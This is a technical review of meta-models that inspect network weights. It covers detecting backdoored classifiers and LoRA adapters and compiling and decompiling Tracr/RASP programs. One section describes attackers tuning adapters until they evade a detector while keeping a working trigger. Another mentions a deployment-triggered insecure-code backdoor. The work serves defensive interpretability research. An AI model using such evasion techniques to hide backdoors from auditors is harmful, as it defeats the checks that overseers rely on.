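
Both methods work only if the backdoor also affects the network's answers to inputs without the trigger. This seems common in classifiers. Xu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 97%, and around 90% for a version built to withstand attackers who know how the detector works. Backdoors are harder to detect in language models that write free text. In *PEFTGuard* (2024), Sun, Cong and colleagues applied the method to LoRA adapters. It was right 88% of the time for sentiment classifiers but 51% for models that follow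 general instructions, where guessing would give 50%.

### Using the parameters as input

In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a meta-model to detect backdoors from a network's parameters, without querying the network. They trained it on about 4,000 clean and backdoored convolutional networks, all CIFAR-10 classifiers. It was over 99% accurate when the test networks' triggers came from the same distribution as those in training, meaning that the same procedure generated them, although the exact triggers may have been new to the meta-model. For triggers from other distributions, Langosco and colleagues claim only "some success".

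The gap suggests that the meta-model learned, at least in part, what particular kinds of trigger do to the weights rather than what all backdoors have in common. This is plausible because networks detect different triggers in different ways. Detecting a small bright patch takes filters that respond strongly to one local pattern, while detecting a faint watermark across the whole image requires adding up many weak signals. Training a meta-model only on networks with patch triggers wouldn't push it to learn what watermark triggers do to the weights.

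In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) provide more detailed evidence with a much simpler meta-model. They subtract the weights of the shared pretrained model, divide each weight array by its standard deviation, select the 1,000 individual weights that best separate clean from backdoored networks, and fit a logistic regression to them. They tested this on rounds of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, in which teams competed to detect backdoors. In five of six rounds on the public leaderboard, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00. In the other, round 13, it was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The test networks in that round had different triggers from the training networks and also differed in other ways.

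A weight-based detector can sometimes find backdoors whose triggers it wasn't trained on. Huster and colleagues also trained Fashion-MNIST classifiers with two triggers, a checkerboard that changes few pixels and a watermark that changes every pixel slightly. A detector trained on watermark networks scored 0.83 and 0.97 on checkerboard networks of two architectures, and one trained on checkerboard networks scored 1.00 and 0.99 on watermark networks, so some of the signal must be common to both triggers.

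These classifiers started from random weights, so their neurons had no common order. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted all the values within each weight array, which amounts to a very detailed set of percentiles. Without sorting, the four scores fell to between 0.45 and 0.63. Sorting hurt detection in networks fine-tuned from a common ancestor, presumably because a weight's position is informative in those networks. It lowered the AUROC for one group of ResNets from 1.00 to 0.80.

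Larger networks are harder to check. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that a large network has spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. They warn that the measured decline may have other causes, such as the larger number of features the detector has to learn from. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach overall, especially for larger models. It works backwards from a network to an input pattern that sets off the backdoor, and takes far more computation than weight analysis. According to Huster and colleagues, the only method to exceed 0.8 in round 13 used a form of trigger inversion.

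### Detectors for LoRA adapters

Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Their detector multiplies out each adapter's update to the query and value matrices in every layer, stacks the results and feeds them to a small convolutional network. It was between 98% and 100% accurate on attacks it was trained on.

They then trained detectors on one attack and tested them on others. All the adapters in this test sort news articles by topic. The triggers were a fixed sentence, a rare word such as "cf", a particular sentence structure and a biblical writing style. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the AUROC.

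| Trained on | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.3%, 0.996 | 54.3%, 0.851 | 54.3%, 0.892 | 64.3%, 0.965 |
| Rare word | 50.0%, 0.670 | 100%, 1.000 | 50.0%, 0.722 | 50.0%, 0.662 |
| Sentence structure | 61.3%, 0.845 | 56.7%, 0.828 | 99.3%, 0.998 | 95.3%, 0.986 |
| Biblical style | 50.0%, 0.718 | 50.0%, 0.795 | 50.0%, 0.849 | 100%, 1.000 |

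Many detectors rank adapters from an unfamiliar attack fairly well but classify them no more accurately than guessing, because nearly all the scores fall on the same side of the threshold. A better threshold would fix this, but finding one takes labelled examples of the new attack. Training detectors on three attacks, with a loss that groups adapters by label, and averaging several detectors raised accuracy on the fourth attack to between 90% and 95%. That is a large improvement, though the base model and task were the same as in training.

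A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUROC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. It ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A detector trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate, so clean and backdoored adapters clearly differ there too, but the difference that the LoRA detector relied on is reversed. That difference was probably a side effect of how the adapters were made.

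Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use only 20 numbers, five statistics for each of the four attention updates in one layer. They expected a backdoor to concentrate an update in a few directions, because it is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response. Two of the statistics measure this from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …:

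E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ and H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσᵢ.

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give E = 0.8 and H = 0.64, while the more even values 4, 3 and 3 give E = 0.4 and H = 1.09. A logistic regression on the 20 numbers correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for each of three model families. However, the test adapters had the same two triggers as the training adapters, and each family needed its own detector.

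Lelle's results show that a detector with a perfect score can fail when the model or the adapter's rank changes. One statistic, the variation in update size across an adapter's matrices, had an AUROC of 1.000 on 34 adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUROC was 0.65, because the random seed affected it more than the poisoning did. A threshold that gave no false alarms at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Users can read the rank from the adapter's files, but they need adapters already known to be clean or backdoored to set a threshold for it. Lelle's alternative detector, which runs the model with a range of phrases in front of the prompts, worked on the larger model without adjustment.

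Other methods need no backdoored examples. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) fits a statistical model to the weights of clean face recognition networks and flags any network whose weights are improbable under that model. It caught every backdoored network in its tests, but it could also flag a clean network trained in an unusual way. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the strongest directions in a language model's weight difference and checks whether the model's activations align unusually closely with them as it runs. It detected a median of 99.8% of backdoor uses. *Weights could be helpful for interpretation*, a post on the method, reports that it caught the first use 56–100% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. This monitoring protects a deployed model, but it can't establish before deployment that a model is clean, because there is nothing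 to detect until someone uses the trigger.

Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Sun and colleagues simulated attackers who train their own copy of the detector and adjust an adapter's weights until the adapter passes. They conclude that evasion has considerable drawbacks for the attacker, but many attackers would be satisfied with the results of one method, in which every adapter escaped detection, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97%, and the trigger still worked 46% of the time on average.

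### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Nearly all these tests use collections where a large share of the networks have backdoors. The share is presumably far smaller among networks on a public website, so most alarms there could be false, as in the earlier example of screening for a rare training class.

Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detector catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

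99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

About ten out of eleven alarms are false. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Even a detector that raises no false alarms in testing must be tested on about 3,000 clean models to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 clean adapters per family, which is enough to rule out only rates above about 6%. At a 6% rate, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

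A detector's threshold for flagging a network should depend on how common backdoors are. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that Xu and colleagues' detector uses the median score of its training networks as the threshold. That is reasonable when half the networks have backdoors, but a website with few backdoored models would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more of them.

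A second test on the 1,098 flagged models could remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 98 backdoored models and 10 clean ones would remain, so 91% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two detectors that both respond to the size of an update would not make independent mistakes, so it makes more sense to follow weight analysis with a test that runs the model.

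### Undetectable backdoors and unplanned ones

Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can find, even with full access to the weights. The forum post *What progress have we made on automated auditing?* notes that their proofs for full access cover models built on random features, which are much simpler than a modern language model. These proofs also concern an attacker who deliberately hides the backdoor, so they leave open whether a detector could find trigger-dependent behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training.

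Networks can develop backdoor-like behaviour without anyone planting it. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", which are shortcuts learned from training data, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. Some networks labelled clean in a detector's training set may therefore contain such shortcuts, and some apparent false alarms may be justified. Qin, Hua and colleagues are concerned about more serious cases, such as a language model that writes insecure code when it detects that it has been deployed. Their tools, which use a model's internal activations to reconstruct what triggers a behaviour, worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Training a meta-model to detect accidental cases would require a collection of networks known to have them, but researchers deliberately planted the backdoors in the collections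 above.

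## Making networks whose program is known

Researchers can train a backdoor detector because they know which networks they planted backdoors in. To train a meta-model that outputs explanations, they need networks paired with correct explanations, which hardly any trained networks have. People have reverse-engineered parts of some trained networks, but *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) notes that this takes a lot of manual work and that even careful analyses can be incomplete or inaccurate. Researchers can instead write the program first and then build a network that runs it.

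### A short program in RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Most variables in RASP hold one value for each position in the input. Every program starts with two of these: the tokens, and their indices (0, 1, 2 and so on). The version of RASP that Lindner and colleagues use has five main operations:

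- **Select** compares two variables at every pair of positions. The result is a selector, a table of ones (selected) and zeros.
- **Selector width** counts the ones in each row of a selector.
- **Aggregate** averages a variable over the positions selected in each row.
- **Map** applies a function to each value of one variable.
- **Sequence map** applies a function to two variables, position by position.

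The following program marks the letters that occur more often than average in a word. The last column shows the values for the input "tree".

| Variable | Operation | Values for t, r, e, e |
|---|---|---|
| same | select pairs of equal tokens | rows 1000, 0100, 0011, 0011 |
| count | selector width of *same* | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| all | select every pair | 1111 in every row |
| mean | aggregate *count* using *all* | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
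| excess | sequence map: *count* − *mean* | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| common | map: 1 if *excess* > 0, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The first two lines are a complete program for counting how often each token occurs.

In RASP, information can move between positions only through a selector, just as it moves between tokens in a transformer only through attention. The map and sequence map operations handle each position separately, like the feed-forward layers. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers.

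### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Lindner and colleagues' Tracr is a compiler that calculates a transformer's weights from a RASP program, without any training:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length.
3. Translate each node separately into an attention head, a feed-forward block or both.
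4. Assign these components to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Independent operations can share a layer.
5. Connect the components into a single model.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The components pass values to one another through the residual stream, a vector that the transformer keeps for each token and every layer adds to. Tracr reserves separate, named directions in this vector for each variable. A categorical variable has one direction per possible value. For the letter e, the direction "tokens:e" holds a 1, while "tokens:t" and "tokens:r" hold zeros. A numerical variable has a single direction that holds the number.

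Tracr turns selectors into attention heads. For *same*, it sets the query and key matrices so that two positions with equal tokens get a score of 100 and other pairs get 0. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Positions that score 0 get practically no weight when others score 100, so the matching positions share the attention equally.

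This gives an average, as aggregate requires, but selector width needs a count. Tracr computes the count using a marker that it requires at the start of every input. The head attends to the marker and the w matching tokens, copying a 1 from the marker and nothing from the tokens. Its output is therefore 1/(1 + w), which is 1/2 for the t in "tree" and 1/3 for each e. A feed-forward block then calculates 1/x − 1 to recover the counts 1 and 2. In his master's thesis, *Inverse Tracr* (2023), Baker follows the same calculation through the compiled matrices for the word "hello".

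Maps become feed-forward blocks. For categorical variables, the block is a lookup table with an entry for each possible value. A sequence map needs an entry for each pair of values from its two variables, or 400 entries if each variable has 20 possible values. For numerical variables, the block divides the input into small ranges and assigns an output to each.

Tracr doesn't accept every RASP program. An aggregate on a categorical variable may select only one position per row, because averaging the directions for t and r would give half of each, which isn't a letter. Tracr also rules out most selectors that combine two conditions with "and" or "or", although programmers can usually rewrite them.

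Reserving directions for each variable throughout the network makes the weights much sparser than ordinary training does. One of Lindner and colleagues' example networks calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its residual stream has 14 directions, 12 of which hold the input, and two of its four layers do nothing.

### Generating programs at random

A compiler solves only half the problem, because a meta-model may need hundreds of thousands of programs to learn from. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated theirs at random. Their generator keeps a pool of available variables, which at first contains only the tokens and indices, and repeats these steps:

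1. Pick one of the five operations at random, favouring those that are common in hand-written programs.
2. Fill each of its inputs with a random variable of the right type from the pool. If the operation also needs a function, such as "x > y", take one from a fixed list.
3. If the pool has no suitable variable, try another operation. If no operation fits, start the program again.
4. Add the result to the pool as a new variable.

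In the first phase, variables stay in the pool after use, so the pool grows. Once it reaches a set size, the second phase begins and the generator removes each variable it uses. Suppose the pool then contains five variables. A sequence map that combines two of them removes both and adds one, which leaves four. A map removes one and adds one, so the number stays the same. After four operations that each combine two variables, one variable is left and becomes the program's output. Every line therefore feeds into the output.

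Many of the resulting programs are unusable. Thurnherr and Riesen run each one on test inputs and through Tracr's built-in validator, and they reject it if:

- Tracr can't compile it;
- it has more than two sequence maps, which can stretch compilation from under a second to several minutes;
- it is longer than 15 lines;
- it breaks Tracr's rule on averaging.

They describe the last rule as a ban on averaging non-categorical values, the opposite of Lindner and colleagues' account. This is probably a slip, since it makes no sense to average categories. Tracr's validator does the filtering, so the wording shouldn't have affected the dataset.

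About 533,000 programs remained, with 5 to 12 lines each, and Tracr compiled them into transformers with 8 to 42 weight matrices. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs on 1,000 test inputs as at least one other program, and about 5% had identical code. Different programs may even compile to the same weights, in which case a meta-model can't tell which program the weights came from. Duplicates also create a risk of leakage. Thurnherr and Riesen generated 1,000 test programs independently, but they don't mention removing any that also appear in the training set.

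Baker's generator also picks operations at random and fills in variables of the right type, but it never empties its pool. After writing a set number of lines, it removes unused variables by finding the longest chain of operations, making the end of that chain the output and deleting every line that the output doesn't depend on. This shortens programs by 30% on average, so the generator discards any that end up too short. To make long chains more likely, it favours recent variables as inputs.

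Baker also tried to avoid operations that always give the same result, such as "x < 6" when x ranges from 1 to 5. The generator therefore takes its constants from the same range as the program's inputs. This works less well later in a program, where earlier operations have changed the range, and Baker found that longer programs in particular often had uninformative outputs.

Compilation was the slowest step. A 30-line program took about 0.2 seconds on average, but some took 15 seconds and others never finished. Baker's script stops compiling any program that takes longer than 60% of the earlier ones did. With 12 processor threads, it produced about 55 programs per second, enough for 800,000 in under a day.

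These time limits also change the mix of programs. Large lookup tables are slow to build, so programs that combine several variables with many possible values are probably rarer in both datasets than among all the programs RASP allows.

### What random programs lack

One of the two sample programs in Baker's thesis shows how little a random program may do. It has eight lines, including two attention operations. One line subtracts the tokens from themselves, which gives 0 at every position. All the other lines use only these zeros, the indices and constants, so the output depends on the length of the input, not on its tokens. Even if a meta-model reproduced all eight lines correctly, a reader would still have to work out that most of them are pointless.

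The intermediate steps in programs that people write usually have a purpose. Lindner and colleagues' program for sorting distinct numbers first uses a selector width to count the numbers smaller than each one. This count is the number's position in the sorted list, and a second selector then moves the number there. Thurnherr and Riesen's generator uses each operation about as often as human programmers do, but it doesn't copy how they combine operations. Training on its output therefore gives a meta-model no evidence that counting smaller numbers and then moving each number to the resulting position is a common pattern.

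Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, make a similar criticism of random programs and offer 121 purposeful ones as an alternative. They had GPT-4 write a program for each of 121 tasks, such as replacing every token with 0 or 1 depending on whether its index is even or odd. Only 49 were correct, and they wrote the rest by hand. To count as correct, a program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
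2. It gives the same outputs as an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's validator.
4. Tracr compiles it.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs.

The last check matters because a compilation error would attach the wrong explanation to a network. Most of the programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, though one uses 43. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

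Thurnherr and Scheurer then tested whether language models could write such programs. With 20 examples in the prompt and up to five attempts per task, GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of 101 tasks, mostly the easy ones. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so its difficulty was with RASP, not the algorithms. Newer models would probably do much better, which could make it practical to build large collections of programs written for a purpose. TracrBench is currently far too small to train a meta-model, but it could be a demanding test for one trained on random programs.

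### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks with known programs and more natural weights, so they trained new transformers to imitate compiled ones. Copying the outputs would not be enough, because the new network could get the same answers in another way. They therefore matched each attention head and feed-forward layer in the compiled network to a component of the new one. The new network also has spare heads with no counterpart. Training penalizes it in three cases:

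- It gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
- It responds differently from the compiled network when both have the output of a matched component swapped for that component's output on another input.
- Its answer changes after the same kind of swap in a spare component.

The program for common letters shows how the second penalty works. If the program runs on "tree" but its counts are replaced with those from "noon" (2, 2, 2 and 2), the mean becomes 2, so no letter is above average and the output changes from 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0, 0, 0, 0. The new network's output has to change in the same way. If the network had learned to spot double letters without counting, it would still mark both e's.

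An earlier version of the method lacked the third penalty, and the spare components in the networks it produced often affected the answers. With the penalty, Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they passed every swap test on held-out inputs. The explanations are still slightly less certain than for compiled networks, because setting spare components to zero, which training never did, could change the answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may not follow their programs entirely, but note that many researchers consider setting components to zero an unreliable test.

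InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 of which imitate Tracr networks. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 of these, and the other 59 programs came from TracrBench. The remaining network follows a simplified version of a mechanism researchers found in GPT-2 that identifies who receives something in sentences such as "John gave the drink to". Each network usually took between one and eight hours to train on one GPU. Even at one hour each, retraining Thurnherr and Riesen's 533,000 networks this way would take about 61 years on a single GPU.

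The same method can produce many networks for one program. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva then trained 100 networks to follow each program. All 600 do the same task with at least 96% accuracy, so a meta-model that recognized only the task could not tell which of the six programs a network follows. Researchers could use collections like this to test whether a meta-model recovers the program itself.

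### Loops and larger programs

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) is a language and compiler for programs that RASP and Tracr handle badly. It supports loops by compiling to transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and can stop when the program finishes.

Their example determines whether a sequence has an odd number of ones. At the start, each position holds its own digit, and only the first position counts as finished. In each pass through the layer, an unfinished position whose left neighbour has finished becomes 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are equal. For the input 1, 0, 1, the first pass sets the second position to 1, and the second pass sets the third to 0. The final 0 means the number of ones is even. With more passes, the same weights work for longer sequences, up to the maximum length set at compilation.

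ALTA also avoids Tracr's large lookup tables. It represents a feed-forward layer as a list of rules, such as "if the left neighbour has finished and its value is 1, and this position has not finished and its value is 0, set the value to 1". The layer needs about one hidden neuron per rule. A full table for checking whether five letters form one of 1,000 listed words would need 26⁵ entries, almost 12 million, but about 1,000 rules would be enough. A generator of ALTA programs could therefore include programs that Thurnherr and Riesen had to reject because Tracr compiles them too slowly. Shaw and colleagues provide the language and compiler but not a large collection of programs, so someone would still have to build the generator.

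Both languages leave out much of what trained language models do. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its components often raise or lower some of them slightly. RASP and ALTA programs instead give one answer at each position. Their selectors either include a position or exclude it, whereas trained attention heads can give every position a different weight. A meta-model that can only output RASP cannot describe such a network exactly, however many programs it was trained on.

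## Training a decompiler and scoring it

Thurnherr and Riesen used their 533,000 pairs of programs and compiled networks to train a decompiler, a meta-model that outputs a program. They treated decompiling as a translation problem and adapted the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, to take weight matrices as input instead of sound.

### From matrices to lines of code

The decompiler works in four steps:

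1. Flatten each weight matrix into a list of numbers, add a short description of the matrix (its shape, its layer and head, and its role, such as query or feed-forward) and pad the list with zeros to a fixed length. Each matrix becomes one token.
2. Run an encoder with four transformer layers over these tokens.
3. Run a decoder, also with four layers, which writes the program one symbol at a time. At each step it uses the encoder's results and the symbols so far to choose among 32 options.
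4. Group the symbols in fours. Each group is one line of the program, with a function and up to three inputs.

Thurnherr and Riesen also tried making one token per layer, and cutting the full list of weights into pieces. One token per matrix worked best, by a small margin. They avoided having the decoder write ordinary text because it would have to learn which of a huge number of possible strings are valid code.

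In this format, the earlier program that marks a word's common letters takes 24 symbols:

| Line | Function | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | select | x = y | tokens | tokens |
| 2 | selector width | line 1 | empty | empty |
| 3 | select | always true | tokens | tokens |
| 4 | aggregate | line 3 | line 2 | empty |
| 5 | sequence map | x − y | line 2 | line 4 |
| 6 | map | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | line 5 | empty |

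This design doesn't account for neuron order. It can still work because Tracr is deterministic and lays out its networks in a regular way, but the decompiler would probably make mistakes on a copy of a network with its neurons reordered.

### Four scores

Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs and scored its output in four ways:

- Token accuracy is the share of symbols that match the original program at the same position.
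- Exact match is the share of programs with every symbol right.
- The compilation rate is the share of outputs that are valid programs.
- Functional equivalence is the share of outputs that compute the same function as the original.

Token accuracy is easy to calculate, and Thurnherr and Riesen used it to choose the decompiler's settings, but they acknowledge that its practical value is unclear. Suppose the decompiler gets one symbol of the common-letters program wrong, writing "x ≠ y" in line 1. Its token accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but line 2 now counts the letters that differ from each letter. For "tree", the counts are 3, 3, 2 and 2, so the program marks the t and the r instead of the two e's.

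Token accuracy can also be low when the program is correct. If the decompiler puts line 3 first and renumbers everything correctly, the program still does exactly the same thing. But 12 of the 24 symbols no longer match, so token accuracy is 50%.

High token accuracy is also compatible with few exact matches. If each symbol is right with probability p, independently of the others, a program of n symbols is entirely right with probability pⁿ. For ten lines, or 40 symbols, and a token accuracy of 97%, that is

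0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30.

Errors aren't really independent, though. If they were, 97% accuracy per symbol would get at least 90% of the symbols right in over 99% of such programs. When the decoder received the correct earlier symbols, about 30% of the test programs were perfect, about 85% were at least 90% right, and the worst was 68% right. These figures put the average symbol accuracy between 90% and 97%, and suggest that errors are concentrated in a minority of difficult programs.

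### Writing freely and with a correct prefix

The decoder can predict each symbol from the correct earlier symbols, or it can write freely, predicting each symbol from those it has already produced. Only free writing is possible for a network whose program nobody knows.

| Score | With the correct prefix | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent | 41% | 73% |

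The decoder does better on equivalence without help. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest this is because, when it receives its own output, it can stay consistent with its earlier decisions.

The common-letters program shows how this could work. Lines 1 and 3 don't depend on each other, so the decoder may reasonably start with line 3, which selects every pair of letters. When it writes freely, it can fit the remaining lines around that choice and produce an equivalent program. When it is given the correct prefix instead, its first line still selects every pair, but its later predictions assume that line 1 selected equal letters. Line 2 counts the letters that line 1 selects, which are now all the letters in the word. Each count then equals the mean, so the program marks nothing, even though each prediction was reasonable given the prefix.

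A similar clash within a line can stop the program from compiling. If the decoder chooses "map" where the original has "selector width", it still receives "selector width" next and predicts the inputs for that, so the finished line has a map with no function to apply. The scores of 60% and 41% are therefore for programs assembled from separate predictions, and are weak evidence of how well the decompiler would do in use.

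The drop in exact matches needs a different explanation. If the decoder always output its most probable symbol, the exact-match score would be the same in both modes, because a decoder that makes no mistakes receives the same symbols either way. Perhaps it sometimes output less probable symbols when writing freely, or the two tests differed in some other way.

In free writing, 18% of the outputs compile but compute the wrong function. These outputs are the most misleading because they look like valid explanations, but an analyst can catch many of them by running the program and the network on the same inputs. There is no similarly simple check when a meta-model names a network's undisclosed training data.

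### An earlier attempt

Baker had tried the same task in 2023 with a different design. His meta-model is based on GPT-2 and has 774 million parameters. It takes the weights in pieces of up to 512 numbers, each labelled with its parameter type, and outputs all the lines of the program at once. Each line has a fifth symbol for the variable that stores its result.

| | Thurnherr and Riesen | Baker |
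|---|---|---|
| Training programs | 533,000 | about 900,000 |
| Program length | 5 to 12 lines | up to 15 lines |
| Token accuracy | 90–97%, with the correct prefix | 73% |
| Exact match | 26%, writing freely | 0.3–0.4% |
| Functional equivalence | 73%, writing freely | not reported |

The two scores of 73% measure different things, so their match is a coincidence. The programs also differ in length and variety, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the design.

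Still, the design probably matters, because a model that outputs every line at once can't adjust later lines to earlier choices. Baker expected that writing programs one step at a time would make them more coherent, but this takes more computation and he ran out of time to test it.

He dealt with the ordering problem differently, by sorting the lines of every program. Lines that depend only on the input come first, followed by lines that depend on one earlier step, and so on, with ties in alphabetical order. The meta-model followed this order in all the outputs he inspected. But if it leaves out a line, every later line moves up one place and may count as wrong. Some of his low scores therefore make the program look worse than it is.

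Baker's meta-model did worst on map operations. When a map and an aggregate can run in parallel, Tracr puts their feed-forward parts into one block, and the meta-model often missed the map in those blocks. It also confused functions that do similar things. It got only about 10% of even its training programs entirely right, so memorizing the training set can't have been its only problem.

Baker later worked with Langosco, one of his thesis supervisors, on *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* (2024). *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) groups the 2024 paper with the two decompilers above as attempts to recover RASP programs from Tracr's networks.

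### How much is recall?

A decompiler could reproduce a test program by recognizing a network it saw in training. If 5% of test programs also appeared in the training set, matching the rate of duplicated code in Thurnherr and Riesen's sample of 10,000 programs, such recognition could explain at most 5 of the 26 percentage points of exact matches. But the training set has 533,000 programs, 53 times as many as the sample, so the real overlap could be much larger.

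Shared behaviour, which applied to about 60% of the sample, makes a wrong guess more likely to match the target program's behaviour by luck. For example, if many random programs output the same constant, a decompiler that always wrote one of them would get a respectable score. Shared behaviour isn't evidence of memorization, though, because programs with the same behaviour can have quite different weights.

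Two simple baselines would help to interpret the 73%. One always outputs a program with the most common behaviour. The other finds the training network with the most similar weights and copies its program. So would a separate score for test programs whose code and behaviour are both absent from the training set. Thurnherr and Riesen report none of these, so it is hard to say how much of the 73% comes from working out unfamiliar programs. I would guess a substantial part does, since there are so many ways to combine the operations.

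Another test is to damage the subject network. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) did this with a meta-model that identifies which ImageNet class an image classifier was trained to recognize. Its first guess was right for 71.3% of intact classifiers. Atkinson reordered the neurons in one layer without moving the matching weights, which should ruin the classifier. The meta-model did worse but still much better than chance, and its accuracy kept falling as he scrambled more layers. The meta-model must have relied partly on features that remain when the network no longer works. A decompiler that still wrote the original program for a scrambled Tracr network would have the same weakness.

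### Equivalence on a sample of inputs

Testing programs on a sample of inputs can miss rare differences. Two programs that differ on 0.1% of inputs have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of agreeing on all 1,000 inputs in a random sample. If they differ on 0.5%, the chance is below 1%. A test of this size therefore usually catches ordinary mistakes but is likely to miss a backdoor that responds to one rare input.

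Testing every possible input can avoid this problem for small networks. With five tokens and up to five positions, there are only 3,905 inputs.

Even if the program and the network agree completely, the network may still follow different steps. For a stricter check, an analyst can compile the decompiler's program with Tracr and compare the resulting weights with the network's. If they are identical, the weights provide no evidence against that program.

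The weights may not determine which program produced them. In one of Thurnherr and Riesen's examples, the original program and the decompiler's output differ in one function. One version uses the absolute value of x, and the other uses x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These functions differ for negative numbers, but x is a count here and can't be negative. Both versions therefore give the same lookup table and probably compile to the same weights.

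If both versions are equally common, the decompiler will pick the original one half the time, and three such choices in one program would limit exact matches to one in eight. Exact match therefore understates how well a decompiler works, and equivalence is the better score despite its problems.

Even a correct program may take effort to understand. Thurnherr and Riesen say it would be wrong to call these programs human-readable, because a person can take several minutes to work out what 5 to 12 lines of RASP do.

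### Could someone write the decompiler by hand?

The strongest objection to these results is that nobody needs machine learning to invert Tracr. The compiler follows fixed rules, so a programmer could reverse them. Baker describes how this would work:

1. Use the residual stream to find out which variables each block reads and writes.
2. Convert each map or sequence map into a table that lists the output for every possible input.
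3. Convert the comparison in each select operation into a table in the same way.
4. Insert standard code for selector width and aggregate, which always work the same way and differ only in their inputs.

Baker credits this method to Friedman and colleagues (2023), but that seems to be a misreading. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Friedman and colleagues trained a discrete kind of transformer that is easy to convert into a program. Baker gives no score for the hand-written method, so there is no measured baseline. In principle, the method should recover an equivalent program for almost every network that Tracr compiles correctly. It should also separate the merged blocks that confused Baker's meta-model, because each operation in a Tracr network writes to its own part of the residual stream.

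If so, a learned decompiler that gets 73% right is a worse tool for this job. Its success shows that a model can learn to map weights to programs, but not that it can do this for ordinary networks, which lack Tracr's tidy layout.

Baker replies that the hand-written method fails without that layout, whereas one can train a meta-model on messier networks. This is a fair reason to study learned decompilers on easy cases first, but it assumes that hand-designed methods need a layout like Tracr's. Huang and colleagues have since shown that some don't.

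They decompiled small transformers that had learned a single task by ordinary training. Their procedure first replaces the normalization layers with linear approximations and rewrites the network as a program in a new dialect of RASP. The program has a separate variable for every path through the network, so one network with four layers of four attention heads, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, would need 16,201,616 lines. The procedure then removes everything that has little effect on the output, which left three lines for that network. Finally, it replaces the remaining matrices and functions with simple, named operations where it can.

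Huang and colleagues count this as a success if the program and the network make the same predictions on at least 90% of inputs. It worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on, and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules, such as correctly nested brackets). It failed for the tasks and languages where no network could handle longer inputs.

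The procedure has to run each network on many inputs and optimize its pruning from scratch, while a trained decompiler writes its answer from the weights alone. That could make meta-models worthwhile for screening large numbers of networks. They might also help when the procedure fails even though a short program exists. But Huang and colleagues suspect that most of the networks they couldn't decompile follow no short program, so a meta-model trained to write short programs would have no correct answer for those networks.

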